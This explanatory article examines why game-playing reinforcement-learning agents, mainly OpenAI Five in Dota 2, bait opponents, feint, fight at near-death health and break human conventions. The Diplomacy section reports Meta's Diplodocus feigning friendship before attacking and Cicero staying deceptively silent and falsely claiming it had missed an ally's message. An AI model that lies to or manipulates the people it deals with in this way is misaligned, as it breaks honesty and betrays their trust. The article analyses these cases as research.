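# Unusual Play Styles in Game-Playing AI: Baiting, Near-Death Risks and Broken Conventions

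## How does an agent learn to play a competitive video game?

Since 2017, several research groups have trained programs to play competitive video games as well as professional players, and in some cases better. The programs learn by trial and error, over far more games than any person could play, and they often play differently from skilled people. In the team game Dota 2, they have drawn attacks by appearing weak, stayed in fights with almost no health left, and ignored the division of labour that human teams take for granted. Human opponents have found some of this play strange and some hostile.

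An *agent* is a program that observes a game and chooses actions in it. Its *policy* is the learned rule that turns its observations into actions.

### The games

Most of the evidence comes from Dota 2, a game the American company Valve released in 2013. Two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a square map, and each player controls one character, called a *hero*, with its own abilities. Three paths, called *lanes*, connect the bases. Each side sends a steady stream of weak soldiers, called *creeps*, down the lanes. No player controls the creeps, which attack any enemy they meet. Towers along the lanes fire at enemies that come close.

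Heroes grow stronger during a match by killing creeps and enemy heroes. Kills earn experience, which improves a hero's abilities, and gold, which buys equipment. A hero whose health falls to zero dies and returns at its own base after a wait, or at once if the player pays gold for a *buyback*. Until it returns, its team has one fewer hero. Players see only the parts of the map near their own side's units and buildings. A match usually lasts about 45 minutes and ends when one team destroys the ancient, the main building in the enemy base. Some tournaments also hold one-on-one matches.

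Evidence also comes from four other kinds of game. In StarCraft II, each player gathers resources, builds a base and commands an army on a mostly hidden map. Super Smash Bros. Melee is a fighting game in which players knock each other off a stage, and the more damage a character has taken, the farther the next blow sends it. Generals.io is a browser game in which armies grow on a grid and each player searches for the opponent's hidden base, the "general". In racing games, several cars share a track, so a driver can gain a place by going faster or by blocking another car.

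### Observation, action, reward, update

*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error, in which actions that lead to more reward become more likely. The *reward* is a number that the training program computes from events in the game. OpenAI Five, OpenAI's system for playing full five-against-five Dota 2, is a very large-scale example. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes its training in detail.

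The game runs at 30 frames a second, and the agent acts on every fourth frame. Each time, it receives an observation of about 16,000 values, including the health and position of the units its team can see. Its policy is a neural network with about 159 million adjustable numbers, called parameters. The network uses the current observation and a memory of earlier ones to compute a probability for every available action, such as moving to a spot or casting a spell on a particular enemy. On average, 8,000 to 80,000 actions are available, depending on the hero. The program then draws one action at random according to the probabilities. Five copies of the network, one for each hero, repeat this process about 20,000 times in a match. Because the draw is random, low-probability actions still occur occasionally, so training can discover moves that no programmer thought of.

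Next comes the update. Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the basic rule:

Δθ = α (R − b) ∇θ log πθ(s, a)

Here θ stands for the parameters, πθ(s, a) for the probability that the policy gives to action *a* in situation *s*, R for the reward that followed, b for a baseline, and α for the size of the adjustment. The last factor is the direction to move the parameters to make the action more probable. Suppose the agent usually collects 2 points from some situation and this time collected 3. Then R − b is positive, and the action becomes more likely in similar situations. If it had collected 1.5, the action would have become less likely. In practice, the baseline is a prediction from a network trained alongside the policy. OpenAI Five used a refinement called proximal policy optimization, which limits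 how far a single update can shift the policy.

### What counts as reward

The simplest reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It matches the designers' goal exactly, but an untrained agent acts at random and may almost never win, so it has nothing to learn from. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this problem by starting with easier games. They first placed the two generals only two to six cells apart, where random play sometimes captures one, and then widened the gap in stages to at least 17 cells.

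The more common remedy is *shaped reward*, which is extra reward for intermediate events. Firoiu and colleagues gave their Melee agent one point for each knockout, took one away each time it was knocked out, and added a small amount for damage dealt minus damage taken. OpenAI Five's reward covered gold, experience, health and buildings as well as victory. Shaping speeds up learning. In a controlled comparison by Straka and colleagues, Generals.io agents with shaped reward led those with win/loss reward by 150 points on the Elo scale used in chess after one day of training, and by 90 after two days.

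Shaped reward can also pull a policy away from winning, though one form of it does not. Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, used the following formula for a move from situation *s* to situation *s′*:

r(shaped) = r(original) + γφ(s′) − φ(s)

The function φ scores a position, in this case by comparing the two sides' land, armies and castles. Because the factor γ, explained below, is close to 1, an improvement in φ from 0.2 to 0.3 adds about 0.1 to the reward and a fall back to 0.2 subtracts about 0.1, so an agent cannot accumulate bonuses by cycling through the same positions. A result from 1999 guarantees that the policies that were best under the original reward remain best under the shaped one. OpenAI's team modelled its reward only loosely on this scheme, so the guarantee does not hold there. The team found out by accident that an agent could win more often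 without earning more shaped reward. Somebody debugging the network set 128 of its parameters to zero, and the altered version won about 55 per cent of its games against the original while collecting about the same shaped reward.

Rewards also arrive at different times, and training has to weigh them against one another. It does so with a *discount factor*, γ, a number slightly below 1. The quantity that the agent learns to make large is

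r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. Berner and colleagues turn γ into a length of time, the horizon, by the formula H = T / (1 − γ), where T is the game time of one step. In Dota 2 a step lasts 0.133 seconds. With γ at 0.9993, H is about three minutes, and a reward three minutes away counts for a little under four tenths of its face value. The Melee agent of 2017 had a far shorter view. Its designers set the factor so that a reward two seconds ahead counted half, which leaves a reward ten seconds ahead with one thirty-second of its value. A sacrifice now for a gain later can pay only if the gain falls within reach of the discount. When OpenAI resumed the training of a skilled Dota agent with horizons of six to twelve minutes, it won more often than before.

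A two-sided game is *zero-sum*, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. A win/loss reward is already zero-sum, but shaped reward is not, since two teams can both collect gold by leaving each other alone. OpenAI therefore subtracted the average reward of the five enemies from each hero's reward. If a hero earns 1 point for some event and the enemies earn 0.2 on average, the hero's reward is 0.8. Lowering the enemies' average by a point raises a hero's reward as much as earning a point does, so an agent has a reason to hinder its opponents even when it earns no points itself.

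### Practice against copies

The agent usually trains against copies of itself, which is called *self-play*. Its opponents improve as it does, so the task stays hard without strong human players. OpenAI Five played 80 per cent of its training games against its current version and 20 per cent against older ones. The older versions were meant to prevent what the team called strategy collapse, in which an agent beats its immediate predecessor with a narrow set of tricks and loses the ability to handle anything else. OpenAI (2019) put the total at about 45,000 years of play over ten months.

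Designers choose an agent's training opponents in different ways. AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, trained in a "league" where some agents were used only to find weaknesses in others. The 2026 Generals.io agent trained only against the current version of itself.

None of these steps requires an agent to copy human play. OpenAI Five did not learn from human games, except that the team used a list of the items people usually buy for each hero to vary the equipment in training. People still had a large influence, since OpenAI's staff chose what to reward from their own knowledge of Dota, and hand-written scripts bought the items. But a move that no good player would make carried no penalty for being unusual. The agent also doesn't need to know what a move means to a person. It observes information such as health and positions, and the update compares one amount of reward with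 another, so neither step takes into account whether players consider an action brave, rude or stupid.

Other systems start from human games. AlphaStar first learned from replays of winning play by highly rated people. The Melee agent in *Faynt* (Janati, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2026) first learned to predict human button presses from about 840,000 recorded games. Straka and Schmid began with 16,320 games of strong Generals.io players. An odd habit in one of these agents may have come from people, so the origin of its style is harder to establish than with OpenAI Five.

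### The main systems and their results

OpenAI began with the one-against-one form of Dota 2. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), the bot was still losing in May 2017 to a tester of low rank, and by August it was beating the best professionals. The work on five-against-five followed, with a first public win over strong players that OpenAI (2018) reported in August of the next year. Two defeats came later that month at The International, the game's world championship, where the opponents were, as OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) put it, "significantly better human players". The principal matches were these:

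| Date | Opponent | Games won and lost by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2017 (one against one) | Blitz; Pajkatt; CC&C | 3–0; 2–1; 3–0 |
| 9 August 2017 (one against one) | Arteezy | 10–0 |
| 10 August 2017 (one against one) | Sumail | 6–0 |
| 11 August 2017 (one against one) | Dendi, a former world champion | 2–0 |
| 5 August 2018 | Team in the top 0.05 per cent of players | 2–1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 |
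| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming; a team of Chinese stars | 0–1; 0–1 |
| October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 |
| January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 |
| February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG, the reigning world champions | 2–0 |

In the match against OG, an AI system beat the world champions of an esport for the first time. The teams played a slightly reduced version of the game, with 17 heroes to choose from instead of the 117 then in the normal game, and without a few items. From 18 to 21 April 2019 OpenAI let the public play the agent, which won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games. That figure somewhat overstates its strength, because the wins included 3,140 games that people had abandoned. OpenAI then retired OpenAI Five, so every observation of its play dates from 2018 and 2019.

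*A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) treats AlphaStar's 2019 victories over StarCraft II professionals as a milestone for the field. Those wins came in private matches, and AlphaStar lost the live one. Later that year, DeepMind reported that AlphaStar played at Grandmaster level, the top league of the game's public ladder.

The Melee agent of Firoiu and colleagues was a much smaller project. After two weeks of self-play, it faced ten ranked professionals at two tournaments, scoring 65 knockouts and suffering 36. It could play only one character on one stage. It mixed human techniques with "some odd ones too", according to MIT CSAIL's *AI beats pros at Super Smash Bros*. Its strongest successor is Faynt, from October 2026, which controls all 26 characters and won 240 of 244 games against other released Melee agents. Those agents had a built-in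 reaction delay and Faynt did not, and Janati and colleagues have not measured how much that helped. The results give no direct comparison with human professionals because the opponents were all programs.

Generals.io provides the best recent comparison with human players. In 2025, Straka and Schmid's agent reached the top 25 of the one-on-one ladder. Straka and colleagues' 2026 agent surpassed it within about a year. The newer agent trained for seven days on four GPUs, using a win/loss reward and no human games. It ranked first in all ten weekly rankings of a two-month trial and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Superhuman play in a strategy game of this kind therefore no longer requires thousands of processors, a hand-designed reward or human replays.

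### Behaviour, cause and interpretation

Accounts of such play need care. For example, in August 2017, two days before the public match against Dendi, OpenAI's engineers noticed that their newest one-against-one bot lost a lot of health at the start of a game. They thought this was a fault and considered going back to an earlier version. Then they saw that the rest of its play was excellent, and concluded that it was baiting opposing bots into attacking.

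The agent lost health, which anyone can check against a recording. Explaining why training produced this behaviour requires knowing the rewards, how the other bots responded to a weakened enemy, and how the exchange ended. The engineers first interpreted the behaviour as a fault and later as bait, although the bot kept doing the same thing.

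## Why do agents bait their opponents?

*Baiting* means appearing weak so that an opponent attacks and suffers for it. The clearest case in a video game is the one-against-one Dota 2 bot of August 2017, mentioned above. Two of its makers, Greg Brockman and Szymon Sidor, described the episode three months later in an interview, Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017).

### The bait of August 2017

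The team tried out the new version of the bot at about one o'clock on Wednesday 9 August, three hours before its match against the professional Arteezy. Their tester, a semi-professional player, told them it was completely broken, because in the first wave of creeps it took avoidable damage for no advantage he could see. He attacked to show how easy the bot was to kill, but it played extremely well as soon as he came close, and he lost five times before he found a way to beat it. Sidor pointed out that waiting made more sense, since the bot was already at a disadvantage, but it looked so stupid that the tester went for the kill.

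The engineers had a version from Monday that handled the first wave well, but they did not expect it to beat Arteezy. The new version was much stronger after the first wave, so one engineer had Monday's bot open the game and the new one take over. He finished combining them 20 minutes before Arteezy arrived. Nobody knew what would happen at the switch, so Sidor stood beside Arteezy and watched the timer, ready to distract him if the bot did something silly. The combined bot won three games.

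The new version kept training in the meantime. The team had discussed abandoning it for an older experiment but let it run, and after three more hours the tester thought the problem was gone. That version beat Arteezy too. OpenAI attributed the improvement to self-play, in which the bot learned to counter the bait. Brockman called the bait a bad strategy against very good players but a good one against the bots it had trained with. Both accounts come from the team, and neither includes a count of how often the bait worked on those bots.

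Two days earlier, a human professional, Pajkatt, had baited the bot. He lost two games to Monday's version and won the third, in which he bought a magic wand unusually early. The wand stores charges when an enemy casts spells in view, and its owner can later turn them into health. Pajkatt lured the bot into a fight and then healed himself with the wand and other items. The bot was usually very good at predicting who would win a fight, but it had never met an opponent with an early wand, because each bot's equipment in training came from a list of a few dozen sets that didn't include Pajkatt's. OpenAI added his set that night.

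Bait works only while the attacker misjudges how the fight will go. The tester and the bot each attacked because the fight looked easy, but the tester overlooked the bot's skill and the bot overlooked the stored charges, which would decide the outcome in each case.

### How training produces bait

OpenAI rewarded its one-against-one bot for winning and for basic measures such as its health and its *last hits* (the final blows on creeps, which earn gold). It did not reward baiting itself. Losing health lowered the bot's reward, so baiting had to gain more reward than it lost.

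Baiting can arise from the update rule described earlier. Because the program draws actions at random, a bot sometimes stands too far forward and loses health. Its opponents have already learned that attacking a weakened enemy is usually rewarded, so they attack. If the weakened bot then wins the fight, the reward for winning exceeds the penalty for the lost health. The update then makes the whole sequence more likely, including standing too far forward at the start, so baiting becomes more common over many games.

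As baiting spreads, it changes what opponents learn. Attacks on weak-looking enemies end badly more often, so the training updates make them rarer. Once opponents hold back, the baiter loses health for no gain, and baiting becomes rarer too. In self-play the same network plays both sides, so it learns from the experience of both the baiter and the victim. That probably helps explain why three hours were enough. OpenAI did not publish how often the bait appeared over time, so this account is based on how the training works and the outcome the team reported.

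What an agent learns depends on the mistakes its training opponents make. When Straka and Schmid trained their Generals.io agent against opponents that drew their actions at random, new agents concentrated on exploiting the resulting mistakes. Straka and Schmid therefore made the opponents always choose their most probable action, which led to sounder play.

### What bait is worth against a good opponent

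A small game with invented payoffs shows whether baiting can still work when both sides understand it. A player secretly either keeps a reserve, such as a healing item, or spends it on something else, then stands within the opponent's reach. The opponent sees the player's position but not the reserve, and decides whether to attack. The game is zero-sum, and the table gives the player's payoff.

| | Opponent attacks | Opponent stays away |
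|---|---|---|
| Player has a reserve | +1 | +0.3 |
| Player has no reserve | −1 | +0.5 |

A player who stands forward is baiting if it has a reserve and bluffing if it doesn't. If no attack comes, a player with a reserve loses 0.2, because the reserve would have been more useful elsewhere.

Let *p* be the probability that the player keeps a reserve. If the opponent attacks, the player gets on average

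p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

and if the opponent stays away, the player gets

0.3p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 − 0.2p

The opponent will choose whichever is lower, so the player does best when the two are equal. This gives 2.2p = 1.5, so p = 15/22, or about 68 per cent. The opponent's probability of attacking, *q*, follows in the same way. The player expects 0.3 + 0.7q with a reserve and 0.5 − 1.5q without one. These are equal when q = 1/11, and the player then expects 4/11, or about 0.36, a round. Game theorists call such a pair of strategies a *Nash equilibrium*, because neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone.

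In equilibrium the bait rarely works, as only about 6 per cent of rounds involve both a reserve and an attack. The reserve is still useful because the chance of facing one deters some attacks. If the player never kept a reserve, the opponent would attack every time and the player would lose 1 a round.

Against an opponent who always attacks, a player who always keeps a reserve earns 1 every round. Keeping a reserve is the best choice against anyone who attacks more than 1 time in 11, as the bots of August 2017 presumably did until they learned to refuse the bait. But an opponent who notices that the player always keeps a reserve will stay away and hold the player to 0.3, which is less than the equilibrium value. The player then does better without a reserve, but once the player drops it, the opponent does better by attacking, and the reserve becomes worthwhile again.

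Learning programs can repeat this cycle for a long time. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) presents a training method designed to prevent it. Stratego is a board game in which players hide the ranks of their pieces from each other. The method penalizes the agent, DeepNash, for moving away from a reference policy. Once the agent's policy settles, it becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. In simple games, this process is proven to reach an equilibrium. Ordinary self-play has no such guarantee, so a bait that has disappeared can return once opponents forget how to refuse it. OpenAI keeps some older versions as opponents, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

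*On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word *deception* for a player who behaves one way for a while to shape an opponent's expectations and then switches. Its example is the pool shark, who plays badly until somebody agrees to play for money. By this definition, the equilibrium strategy is unpredictable rather than deceptive, because it only randomises. The paper defines a *deception bonus* as the payoff of the best deceptive plan minus the payoff of the best fixed mixture of actions, announced in advance.

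In the game above, this bonus can be large. Suppose the two sides play many rounds, and the opponent learns after each one whether the player had a reserve. The opponent makes the best reply to how often the player has kept a reserve so far, attacking whenever that frequency is below 15/22. A player who knows this can foresee every attack. The player keeps a reserve when an attack is coming and spends it otherwise, so the frequency stays near 15/22. In 22 rounds the player collects about 15 × 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 18.5 points, compared with 8 in equilibrium. The whole gain comes from timing, because the player keeps a reserve just as often as in equilibrium.

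The tester's five defeats resemble the pool shark's trick. He wrongly expected the bot to play the rest of the game as it had played the first wave.

### An opponent that cannot learn

Firoiu and colleagues found a bait in Super Smash Bros. Melee that kept working because the opponent could not adapt. Before they turned to self-play, they trained agents against the game's built-in opponent, which follows a fixed program. Some agents were *actor-critics*, which adjusted the probabilities of actions directly, using the kind of update described earlier. Others were *Q-learners*, which learned to predict the future reward of each available action and usually took one with a high prediction.

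The actor-critics and Q-learners both beat the built-in opponent at its highest difficulty and reached similar average rewards within a day. The actor-critics attacked and counter-attacked much as people do. The Q-learners consistently learned to move to the edge of the stage and let the opponent begin a sequence of two attacks. The first attack hit, but the second missed, and the opponent's own movement carried it off the stage to its death.

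Baiting makes sense given the agent's rewards. Suppose, for illustration, that being hit lowers the agent's reward by 0.1 and the opponent falls two seconds later, when the one point for a knockout is discounted to half. The sequence is then worth −0.1 + 0.5 = 0.4, so the agent gains from being hit as long as the fall reliably follows.

Repeated runs of the same method gave similar results, so the difference in style was not due to chance. The game, the opponent and the reward were also the same, so the choice of learning method was enough to determine whether the agent baited. Firoiu and colleagues do not explain why. The Q-learners later did badly against opponents that were also learning, but reasonably well against fixed ones. The researchers think Q-learners have trouble keeping up with an opponent that changes. A trick that depends on one opponent's fixed habit would also have trouble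 against a changing opponent.

### Feints in Generals.io

An agent can hide more in Generals.io because each player sees only their own territory and the cells next to it, and must infer the rest from a scoreboard of each side's total land and army. Straka and Schmid report that their 2025 agent was skilled at feints. When two armies approached each other, or one chased the other, the agent stepped sideways or moved in some other unexpected direction and got past. Straka and Schmid had not seen some of these movements even from the top human players.

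Unlike the Dota bait, a feint hides where an army is going rather than inviting an attack. But it works for a similar reason. The opponent assumes the army's movement means what it usually does and commits to a response, and the agent gains an advantage when that assumption is wrong.

The evidence for the feints is weaker than the evidence for the agent's strength. Straka and Schmid point to four replays they selected, but do not measure how often the movements occurred or how much they helped. The agent had also started by imitating strong human players, so self-play may have refined a human habit, even if the result looked new to experts.

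### False friendship and silence in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously. The game offers better evidence about deception than most video games because players need allies and must decide whom to trust. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes an expert player's recollections of two Diplomacy agents from 2022, both made by Meta. The player, Markus Zijlstra, helped to develop one of them.

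Diplodocus plays the game without messages, so players can signal only through their moves. In one game it played Italy and Zijlstra played Austria. It moved into one of his home centres early, which players normally treat as an act of war. It then built two fleets, which he took as a friendly sign, and repeatedly ordered its units to support his. The support had no tactical purpose, and he read it as an offer to work together. When he began to cooperate and left himself a little open, Diplodocus immediately launched what he called "a crippling attack".

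Diplodocus probably did not plan this apparent betrayal in advance. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how it chooses its orders. On each turn it considers up to 30 likely actions for every player, looks one turn ahead, and uses a trained network to estimate how good the resulting position is. It does not store a plan to befriend a neighbour and attack later. Its training also included a model of human play, and people use supporting moves as signals, so it could have learned the gesture from them. Offering support may have scored well on one turn because neighbours tend to respond by cooperating, and attacking may have scored well on a later turn because the neighbour was now exposed.

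An expert who reviewed games for Bakhtin and colleagues noted that one version of Diplodocus seemed to reassess its alliances every turn, and that this sometimes wasted its good work in building them. That fits this explanation, since a deliberate deceiver would have less reason to drop an alliance before benefiting from it. However, the network's estimates cover the rest of the game, so they could include the value of a neighbour's misplaced trust. Zijlstra's account of a single game isn't enough to tell which possibility is right.

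Cicero plays the full game of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in ordinary language. Its designers tied its messages to its plans, so it generally did not lie about what it was about to do. Zijlstra thinks this was good strategy, since players trust someone less after catching them in a lie. But when Cicero was about to attack someone, it often sent that player no message. According to Zijlstra, Cicero generated several possible messages, all honest about its intentions, and a filter rejected them all because none would help if sent.

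Cicero's deceptive silences came from combining a rule about honesty with a filter for advantage. People had built both, so Cicero did not have to discover that silence deceives. The honesty rule covered only plans, so it did not prevent lies about the past. After disappointing an ally, Cicero would often open the next round of talks by apologising and claiming, falsely, that it had not seen the ally's message in time. Zijlstra presumes that it picked up this excuse from human games, where people say such things after a silence. He says the excuse worked surprisingly well, provided that Cicero did not use it repeatedly on the same player.

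### Does baiting require a model of the opponent's beliefs?

A person who sets a trap usually thinks about what the other person believes, but an agent may not need to. An agent that has only learned which situations led to reward will bait in similar situations, while one that represents its opponent's beliefs could set a kind of trap that has never earned it a reward. Whether an agent represents those beliefs also matters for whether its deceptive play can be malicious.

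*Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) argues that to deceive another player, an agent must model what that player will make of its actions. The paper gives the example of a red player who has seen the general, a piece whose position matters to both teams. A certain move gives the red player away if the blue player knows this, but may be safe otherwise. An agent that ignores what its opponent knows will therefore sometimes choose the wrong move.

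The Melee trick, by contrast, is the best evidence that reward history alone can produce baiting. The opponent was a fixed program with no beliefs about the agent, so the agent had no such beliefs to model. It only needed to learn that standing in a certain place and taking a hit led to a knockout. Its network was also small, with two layers of 128 units, and had no memory from one moment to the next.

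Poker gives a similar result when both opponents can adapt. Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg (2025), in *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker*, trained two programs against each other for 100,000 games of a simplified poker and then had them play another 100,000. One was a Q-learner, and the other used a game-theory algorithm that tracks how much better each alternative action would have done. The researchers counted a raise with a weak hand as a bluff, and a bluff as successful if the opponent folded at once. The game-theoretic program bluffed more often, but both succeeded at roughly the same rate. A stricter definition of bluffing gave fewer bluffs and the same pattern.

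So a program can learn to bluff without anyone teaching it what a bluff is. However, the experiment counted only behaviour and did not examine what the networks represented, so a program that raised because it overrated its weak hand would also appear to bluff.

DeepNash bluffed at Stratego, sometimes by passing off a strong piece as a weak one, which is a form of bait. It did so even though Perolat and colleagues did not give it a model that tracks what the opponent might be thinking or holding. They did give it part of what such a model would contain. Its input includes the public information about its own pieces, such as whether a piece has moved and which ranks it could still have, so it receives a description of what its opponent could work out. The Generals.io agent's input also marks the cells that the agent knows its opponent has seen. Both agents could learn to link such inputs directly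 to reward or use them to represent the opponent's beliefs, and we cannot tell which from their play alone.

A bot's tactic can also look like deception but have a simpler explanation. The professional Sumail noticed that the 2017 Dota bot had learned to cast its attack spells from outside the enemy's vision. A person who did this might be trying to stay hidden. But OpenAI explains that a spell cast out of sight does not add a charge to the enemy's magic wand, a rule its engineers had not known. The bot could benefit from this rule without representing anything about what its opponent saw or thought. Sidor said that the bait, too, seemed to play with the tester's emotions, but that this was not what had actually happened. By contrast, *Dota 2* (2017), OpenAI's announcement of the win over Dendi, listed tricking and deceiving opponents among the skills that agents must learn.

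Researchers can look inside a network for more direct evidence. *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018) studied agents that had to spread out over different spots on a flat map. The researchers trained a *linear decoder*, a simple program that computes a weighted sum of a network's internal values, to predict where every agent would end up. It succeeded, so each agent's network held information about the others' goals. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) uses the same method on language models to read out hidden facts such as an opponent's strategy or private cards. But bait depends on what the opponent wrongly expects, so a decoder would have to predict that expectation rather than the opponent's goal, strategy or cards.

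A better experiment would adapt the false-belief task from psychology, which *EnactToM* (2026) calls the gold standard for testing whether an agent can represent a belief that differs from reality. In the game with the hidden reserve, the opponent would sometimes scout. During training, the opponent's information would always be either up to date or missing. The researchers would then stop the training, so that the agent cannot learn from the test, and introduce a new situation in which the opponent sees a reserve and leaves, and the player then loses the reserve unseen. The opponent still expects a trap and will stay away, so the player can safely stand forward. An agent that represents the opponent's outdated belief should stand forward at the first opportunity. An agent that has learned to stand forward only when it has a reserve, or when the opponent can currently see one, should hold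 back.

Success would not be fully conclusive, because the agent might have learned a simpler rule, such as "stand forward if the opponent has ever seen a reserve". The researchers could test this by letting the opponent discover the loss before the agent decides. They could then train a decoder to read the opponent's expectation from the agent's network. Because a network can contain information that has no effect on its actions, they would also need to alter the internal values that the decoder relies on. If the agent stopped baiting when those values indicated that the opponent expected a trap, and resumed when they indicated that it did not, the agent would be using a representation of the opponent's belief.

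## Why do agents fight on when they are almost dead?

OpenAI Five risked its heroes' lives even when it was not baiting anyone. *Near-death play* means staying in a fight, or starting one, when a little more damage would be fatal. Skilled human players usually leave earlier to keep a *safety margin*, which is spare health in case they have misjudged the fight.

### What the players saw in August 2018

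The best testimony comes from PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros*, in which three players describe the match they lost to OpenAI Five on 5 August 2018. Most of their team were former professionals who had become commentators.

Merlini had not expected so much *diving*, or chasing an enemy into defended ground at the risk of being killed. "I got dove right as the first creep wave hit," he said, adding that this rarely happens in normal play. Fogged said that human teams approach a fight wondering whether they are stronger, while the agent seemed to know at once and attacked without hesitation.

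MoonMeander recalled that in the second game he was about to kill Lion, one of the agent's heroes, when a courier, the animal that carries items from the base, arrived with a healing salve. Lion used it instantly, which MoonMeander thought no human could have done.

The salve is the only one of these incidents that clearly involves a hero close to death, and it is less impressive than it looked. Hand-written scripts bought the agent's healing items and steered its couriers, so the policy did not time the delivery. The policy chose when to use the salve, but Lion may have used it just to free a slot. nadipity, a member of the OpenAI team who answered questions on Reddit in April 2019, said that heroes often used a delivered item right away to avoid carrying it, especially when their slots were full. Lion also died soon afterwards, when Fogged caught it.

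The rules of the match also made it easier to stay in a fight. Each hero had its own courier, which enemies could not kill, whereas in the normal game at that time each team had one courier, which enemies could kill. With its own courier to bring supplies, a hero can keep fighting at low health for longer. OpenAI dropped this rule before The International later that month. Its defeats there don't show how much the couriers had mattered, because the opponents were also much stronger.

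### When is a dangerous attack worth making?

Suppose that a successful attack raises a team's chance of winning the match by 4 percentage points, and that dying in the attempt lowers it by 6. If the attack succeeds with probability *p*, its average effect is

4p − 6(1 − p) = 10p − 6

points. This is positive whenever *p* is above 60 per cent. A player who waits until success is 90 per cent likely passes up every chance in between. At 75 per cent, for example, an attack gains 1.5 points on average.

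A player who takes that chance will also die one time in four. These deaths look careless to an opponent or a spectator, even though the attacks were worth making. An agent is *risk-neutral* if it values a gamble at its average result, however widely the results vary. Reinforcement learning tends to make agents risk-neutral because it trains them to increase an average over many games.

The score of the 2018 match loosely fits the explanation. According to PC Gamer, the agent led by 13 kills to 4 after ten minutes of the first game, which is about 76 per cent of the kills. In the second game it had more than twice as many kills as the humans after 20 minutes. Both figures are within the range of odds at which a cautious player would avoid a fight. However, they include every kill, whoever started the fight, and a stronger team would win most exchanges even if it never took a risk. To test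 the explanation properly, someone would have to identify the dives and count how they ended.

Human caution can also be sensible when a person's estimates are unreliable. For example, a player might need a 60 per cent chance of success to justify an attack, and judge the chance to be 70 per cent in a situation where such attacks succeed 40 per cent of the time. If the player's judgement and the general record deserve equal weight, the best estimate is 55 per cent, so the attack is a mistake. The player should wait until the attack looks 80 per cent likely to succeed, which raises the combined estimate to 60. A player with better information could attack at a lower estimate without being more willing to take risks.

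### How much health is enough?

The more accurately a player can estimate damage, the less health the player needs to keep in reserve. Suppose a player wants to survive a fight 95 per cent of the time, and the errors in the player's damage estimates follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The reserve then has to be 1.645 times the standard deviation of the errors, which is about 165 health if the standard deviation is 100 and about 16 if it is 10. Heroes start a match with roughly 600 health, so at the same 5 per cent risk of dying, the player with the larger errors turns back with more than a quarter of that left, while the player with the smaller errors fights on with almost none.

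A player who accepts a lower chance of survival needs an even smaller health margin. For a 60 per cent chance, the margins are about 25 and 2.5 health. Near-death play can therefore come from accurate estimates or from a tolerance for dying, and recordings could help show which. If heroes that fight on at very low health nearly always survive, their margins were adequate, but if they often die, the agent is either accepting the deaths or making errors.

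OpenAI Five was accurate partly because the game's programming interface gave it exact numbers for visible units anywhere on the map. A person sees health as a bar, and only for units in the camera's view. The August match also excluded illusions, which are copies of a hero that some abilities create. As Merlini pointed out, this meant the agent never had to work out whether a hero was real.

One Reddit user in nadipity's thread objected that working out the exact damage of three spells and an attack is "out-mathing" a person rather than outplaying them. This probably overstates how much arithmetic the agent does. Nobody gave the network a damage calculator, so it had to learn from experience how the numbers it received related to the results of fights. Still, it had exact inputs and thousands of years of practice with a small set of heroes.

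The agent's reactions were fast but not far outside the human range. It responded to an event in 167 to 267 milliseconds, depending on when the event fell between two observations, with an average of 217. People need about 250 milliseconds to respond to a simple visual signal. The agent's main advantage was that its delay had an upper limit. The same Reddit user gave the example of Lion, who can jump next to an enemy and cast a stun that takes 300 milliseconds. A victim who activates a protective item within that time escapes. The agent could always respond in time, while a person who averages 250 milliseconds will sometimes be late and has to allow for that.

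OpenAI informally tested part of this explanation. Before the August match, it increased the agent's reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds and saw no sign that this changed the play. So very fast reflexes probably did not make the agent aggressive. The agent still had exact information about health and distance.

What the agent could not see was the part of the map hidden from its team, which players call the *fog*. No amount of precision helps against an enemy whose presence is unknown. Suppose that hidden enemies and unexpected choices add an error with a standard deviation of 80 health, independent of the error in calculation. The total is the square root of the sum of the squares:

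√(10² + 80²) ≈ 81 and √(100² + 80²) ≈ 128

The 95 per cent margins are now about 133 and 211, so the precise player needs about two thirds of the other's margin, up from a tenth. Thin margins should therefore work best when both sides can see everything that matters. They nearly can in the first minutes of a lane, which is when Merlini was surprised.

MoonMeander, one of the human players, said before the match that his team could not beat the agent mechanically and would have to use the fog, items and abilities in unexpected ways. During the games, the team escaped several times by turning invisible, and the agent did little to stop them. Pajkatt's magic wand had similarly worked in 2017 because it added health that the bot had not learned to expect.

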